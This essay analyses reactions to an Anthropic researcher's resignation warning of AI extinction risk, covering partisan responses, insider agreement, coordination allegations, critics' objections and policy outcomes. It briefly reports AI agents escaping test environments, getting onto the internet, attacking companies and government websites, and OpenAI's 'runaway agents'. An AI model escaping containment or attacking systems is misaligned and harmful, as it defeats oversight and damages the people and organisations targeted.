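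Other conservatives attacked Coxon himself. Miranda Devine, a columnist at the *New York Post*, compared him to Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate campaigner. The financial website ZeroHedge called the episode a "psy-op", meaning a campaign to manipulate the public's emotions. Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become much more complicated. Marcus, who thought these attacks came mainly from the right, also describes a thread that portrayed Coxon as a Democratic operative without real evidence.

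Devine's comparison of Coxon to Thunberg could do more lasting damage than the insult suggests. Many Republicans already distrust climate campaigners, and readers who see the two as alike will associate AI risk with a dispute in which people took sides long ago. Jacobson and colleagues identified this kind of association as a trigger of partisan reactions to technology.

But many people outside the right dismissed the warning too. Karl Bode and Kat Tenbarge, writing from the left, called it baseless or a kind of hype. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting". He replied that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" given what the chief executives say in public. In Britain, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. The liberal site Talking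 Points Memo recommended Gary Marcus's objections to its readers in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

Whether someone dismissed Coxon did not depend simply on party, but conservatives tended to accuse him of serving a political network, while people on the left tended to accuse him of repeating the industry's advertising. These reactions come from famous people whom journalists chose to quote. Finding out how the left and right responded in general would require a random sample of posts about the thread, sorted by the author's politics and by what the post said.

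### Why this warning and not the others

Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the public was ready for Coxon's warning. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. He says events in 2026 dried the ground out, including the Hugging Face break-in and an OpenAI model's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Coxon gave *Wired* much the same explanation, "basically a question of timing", and pointed to the recent cases of AI escaping test environments.

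Many events that year could have contributed to the reaction to Coxon's thread. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, lists them in order. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, and by July they were attacking other companies. An investigation published in August found that the Hugging Face attack had been worse than OpenAI first disclosed. Sharma resigned before any of these events, and Leike almost two years before them.

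Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. More than a thousand employees of the leading labs signed a statement in July asking for help with a slowdown, and it drew much less attention. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" two days before Coxon resigned. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups that summer had not heard of the break-in.

Coxon's wording probably helped. The thread told readers that two named companies were gambling with their lives, which they could understand without knowing what alignment means. Sharma's letter covered a "whole series of interconnected crises", from bioterrorism to chatbots' tendency to flatter people, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Leike wrote about OpenAI's culture.

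### Did insiders make it spread?

Paddo has a different explanation. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time senior people agreed in public. Hubinger wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team there working on overseeing AI's reasoning, also backed Coxon, as Fortune (2026) reports.

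Paddo borrows a term from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called this a preference cascade. People keep an unpopular opinion to themselves until they see others admit to it, and then many speak up at once.

The order of the posts provides a partial test. X gives each post a number that encodes its publication time. Subtracting one post's number from another's and dividing by 2²² (4,194,304) gives the time between them in milliseconds. The difference between Favreau's post and Coxon's first post is 16,543,488,368,769, which converts to about 3,944,000 milliseconds, or just under 66 minutes. The same calculation gives these times for the others.

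| Who posted | Time after Coxon's first post |
|---|---|
| Favreau | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| Hubinger | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Andrew Yang, former Democratic presidential candidate | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Ackman | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Lieu | 2 hours 52 minutes |
| Bet-David | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Benton | 3 hours 31 minutes |
| Marks | 6 hours 14 minutes |
| El-Sayed | 10 hours 3 minutes |
| Bernie Sanders | 15 hours 10 minutes |

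The times displayed on the posts agree. Coxon's first post appeared at 12:04 a.m. Greenwich time on 9 September and Hubinger's at 1:27 a.m., when it was still the evening of 8 September in Washington.

Favreau reacted 17 minutes before Hubinger confirmed anything, so the thread had already reached at least one prominent person outside the AI industry. That is only one post, though, and everyone else in the table posted after Hubinger. Ackman could have been responding to Coxon, Hubinger or both. Only an hour-by-hour count of views could show how far the thread would have spread without Hubinger's confirmation.

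Benton and Marks spoke up hours later, when the thread had already spread widely and people were demanding to know whether it was true. The attention may also have prompted them to speak up. If so, their agreement can't explain why the thread spread in the first place.

Insiders' confirmation better explains why the story lasted. A company can dismiss a former employee more easily than the person who runs its alignment research. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for public relations professionals, concludes that Anthropic's bigger problem was the colleagues who agreed with Coxon. Their agreement is also better evidence than the number of views, though only of what they believe. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, had already put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

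Hubinger's estimate was for "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but the summary of paddo's essay shortens this to "over 10% this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger has not said how he would spread the risk over the ten years, and he may think the later years are more dangerous.

### The coordination charge

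Sceptics found that the *Journal* had published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that three accounts focused on AI policy had shared the thread within 15 minutes. They thought it looked like a planned campaign.

On 15 September, Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general-purpose AI for decades, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was already worried about AI when he joined OpenAI, rather than a programmer who became frightened by his own work, and that he belonged to an organised movement that knows how to handle the media (Goertzel, 2026). Goertzel accepts that the fear seems heartfelt. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the industry right, also saw what appeared to be a "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation (Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*).

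Lambert had answered the charge five days before Goertzel's post, when it was already circulating. He called the episode "opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told safety groups, and perhaps some politicians, about his plans that morning and asked them to help spread the thread. Lambert considers this normal practice. He also noticed that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. But he thinks nobody involved knew the thread would spread so widely.

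Coxon plainly arranged the newspaper story in advance, as people with something to announce usually do. The evidence that he coordinated with politicians is much weaker. Lambert links to a post by Sanders as an example, but Sanders didn't publish it until late the next morning, Washington time. An ally with advance notice would probably have posted sooner.

On 24 September, the technology publication Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. Citing unnamed sources, it said that DEY., a public relations firm with prominent AI safety clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source said the firm had also booked the safety advocate Nate Soares in advance for interviews timed to coincide with the resignation. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted Pirate Wires' announcement on the conservative forum Free Republic as *Former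 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

If this is true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which would be a fair reason to trust him less on such matters. The allegation about Soares is the more important one. Someone who suddenly receives hundreds of interview requests might well accept a publicist's help, but bookings made beforehand would mean the firm knew what was coming.

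Even so, coordination is a poor explanation for 169 million views. Safety groups have had publicists, donors and friendly journalists for years, and the July statement must have taken a lot of organising. If those methods reliably produced such an audience, several other warnings would have reached one by now.

If Goertzel's account of Coxon's past is accurate, Coxon was already afraid before he joined a lab and may simply have kept his opinion. That weakens the popular reading that he left because he saw something alarming there. His resignation would be weaker evidence about what goes on inside the labs than that of someone who joined without worries, though this has no bearing on whether he is right.

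### Objections to the warning itself

Lambert defends Coxon's sincerity but rejects his forecast. He considers complete human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks people should debate the chance of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or misuse of biology. He also complains that "existential risk" means very different things to different people. If the public argues only about whether everyone will die, it may give too little attention to a disaster that kills a hundred thousand people.

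Lambert also doubts that things will go wrong the way Coxon expects, through recursive self-improvement. As Lambert describes it, believers in this idea observe that progress is fast and already relies on AI tools, and that those tools beat people at some tasks, such as mathematics. They conclude that AI will do more and more of the work on itself until it surpasses people at everything that matters. Lambert thinks they underestimate how much of the work still depends on people, who build the models and decide who gets the computers. He expects AI to remain strong in mathematics and programming and weak in intuition and creativity. He calls this "lossy self-improvement".

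METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests larger gains than one might expect from Lambert's scepticism. But METR measured well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects AI to do best. Only similar gains on vague, open-ended work would show that he is wrong.

Lambert's remaining objection is to the people at the labs, who he says work with a "religious energy" and have lost touch with the world outside. He grants that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did, but says it doesn't follow that their next prediction will be right. That is true, but a good record should still count for something. It should count for more when they predict what AI will be able to do, which they have often got right, than when they predict how eight billion people will respond.

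Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and says it is terrifying that they have found reasons to carry on. But he doesn't accept that their technical skill gives them much understanding of how the world works, or of war. He argues that anyone who claims a superintelligence would lead to human extinction has to explain why it would want to kill people and how it would manage to kill all of them, including those fighting back. He says he has never seen anyone in that camp give a sophisticated answer to the second question, including Yudkowsky and Soares in their book.

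Advocates can reply that nobody can predict the plan of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a reasonable answer to a demand for details, but it doesn't by itself make extinction more probable, since one could say the same of any imagined danger from a cleverer opponent. Marcus's objection is also narrower than it sounds, because killing eight billion people is much harder than causing a collapse that kills millions or taking control of the systems everyone depends on. A permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe.

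He also blames people like Coxon for making the labs richer. Every time they shout that AI will kill us all, he writes, investors "toss in billions more". He gives no figures in his account of the thread, and investors had other reasons to spend money on AI that year.

Security researcher Nathan Hamiel makes Lambert's point about lab culture much more bluntly. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), he calls the claim of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous" and says Coxon has been breathing the fumes of an "AI psychosis factory".

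Someone can reject the extinction claim and still want strict rules. On 5 October Marcus told Fox Business that reckless use of AI would lead to deaths, and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough (Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). Coxon agrees with him on these points.

### Amodei agrees with the man who resigned

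Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei had published his essay on pacing the frontier the day before. According to Osterhout, Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it within a couple of hours.

Paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wanted pacing that would let training continue. Coxon also didn't think a private company should make such decisions, whereas Amodei would have Anthropic set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. Paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

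The first half of that seems too harsh, because a company preparing to sell shares can hardly benefit when its chief executive agrees with a former employee who accuses it of gambling with people's lives. But agreeing is also a good way to soften an accusation. If Amodei had called Coxon a fantasist, he would have started a fight with his own head of alignment science. By agreeing, he shifted the conversation from whether Anthropic should be building superintelligence to how quickly.

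*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, raises the question of whether Coxon would have done more good by staying and pressing his case inside the company. Hubinger said much the same as Coxon in a public post and kept working there, which suggests that Coxon didn't have to choose between his job and speaking out. But Hubinger was replying to Coxon, who had just resigned, and might not have posted otherwise.

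### What had changed by December

Three months later, it is hard to find anything that changed because of the thread and would not have changed otherwise.

| | Before the thread | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who say AI is moving too fast | 63% (YouGov, July) | 64% (AP-NORC, late September) |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders was calling for one by 3 September | Introduced, not passed |
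| Lieu's kill switch bill | Introduced on 23 July | Still in committee |
| Federal review of new models | Voluntary | A further voluntary accord, and a task force to study the risks |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Proposed only after the thread, on 12 September | At work by November |

The polling is the most surprising result. Two weeks after a warning with 169 million views, almost exactly the same share of Americans thought AI was moving too fast as in July, so the thread did not win over large numbers of new people. The two polls came from different pollsters, which could hide a shift of a few points. The thread may also have made people who were already worried more worried, which a question about pace would not measure.

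Sanders and Lieu had planned their bills before Coxon posted his thread, which gave them a new argument. The White House acted after a series of incidents in which AI agents got into government websites, and officials had more reason to respond to those than to a resignation.

The thread's most likely effect was Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators, which Amodei proposed four days later. But he might have been planning them already. He and Coxon had both signed the July statement, and the whole industry was arguing about a slowdown before Coxon resigned. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the row over the thread made Amodei publish sooner or promise more.

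No government has imposed the temporary ban on improving models that Coxon requested. OpenAI paused the training of its top models in September, but it was dealing with runaway agents of its own.
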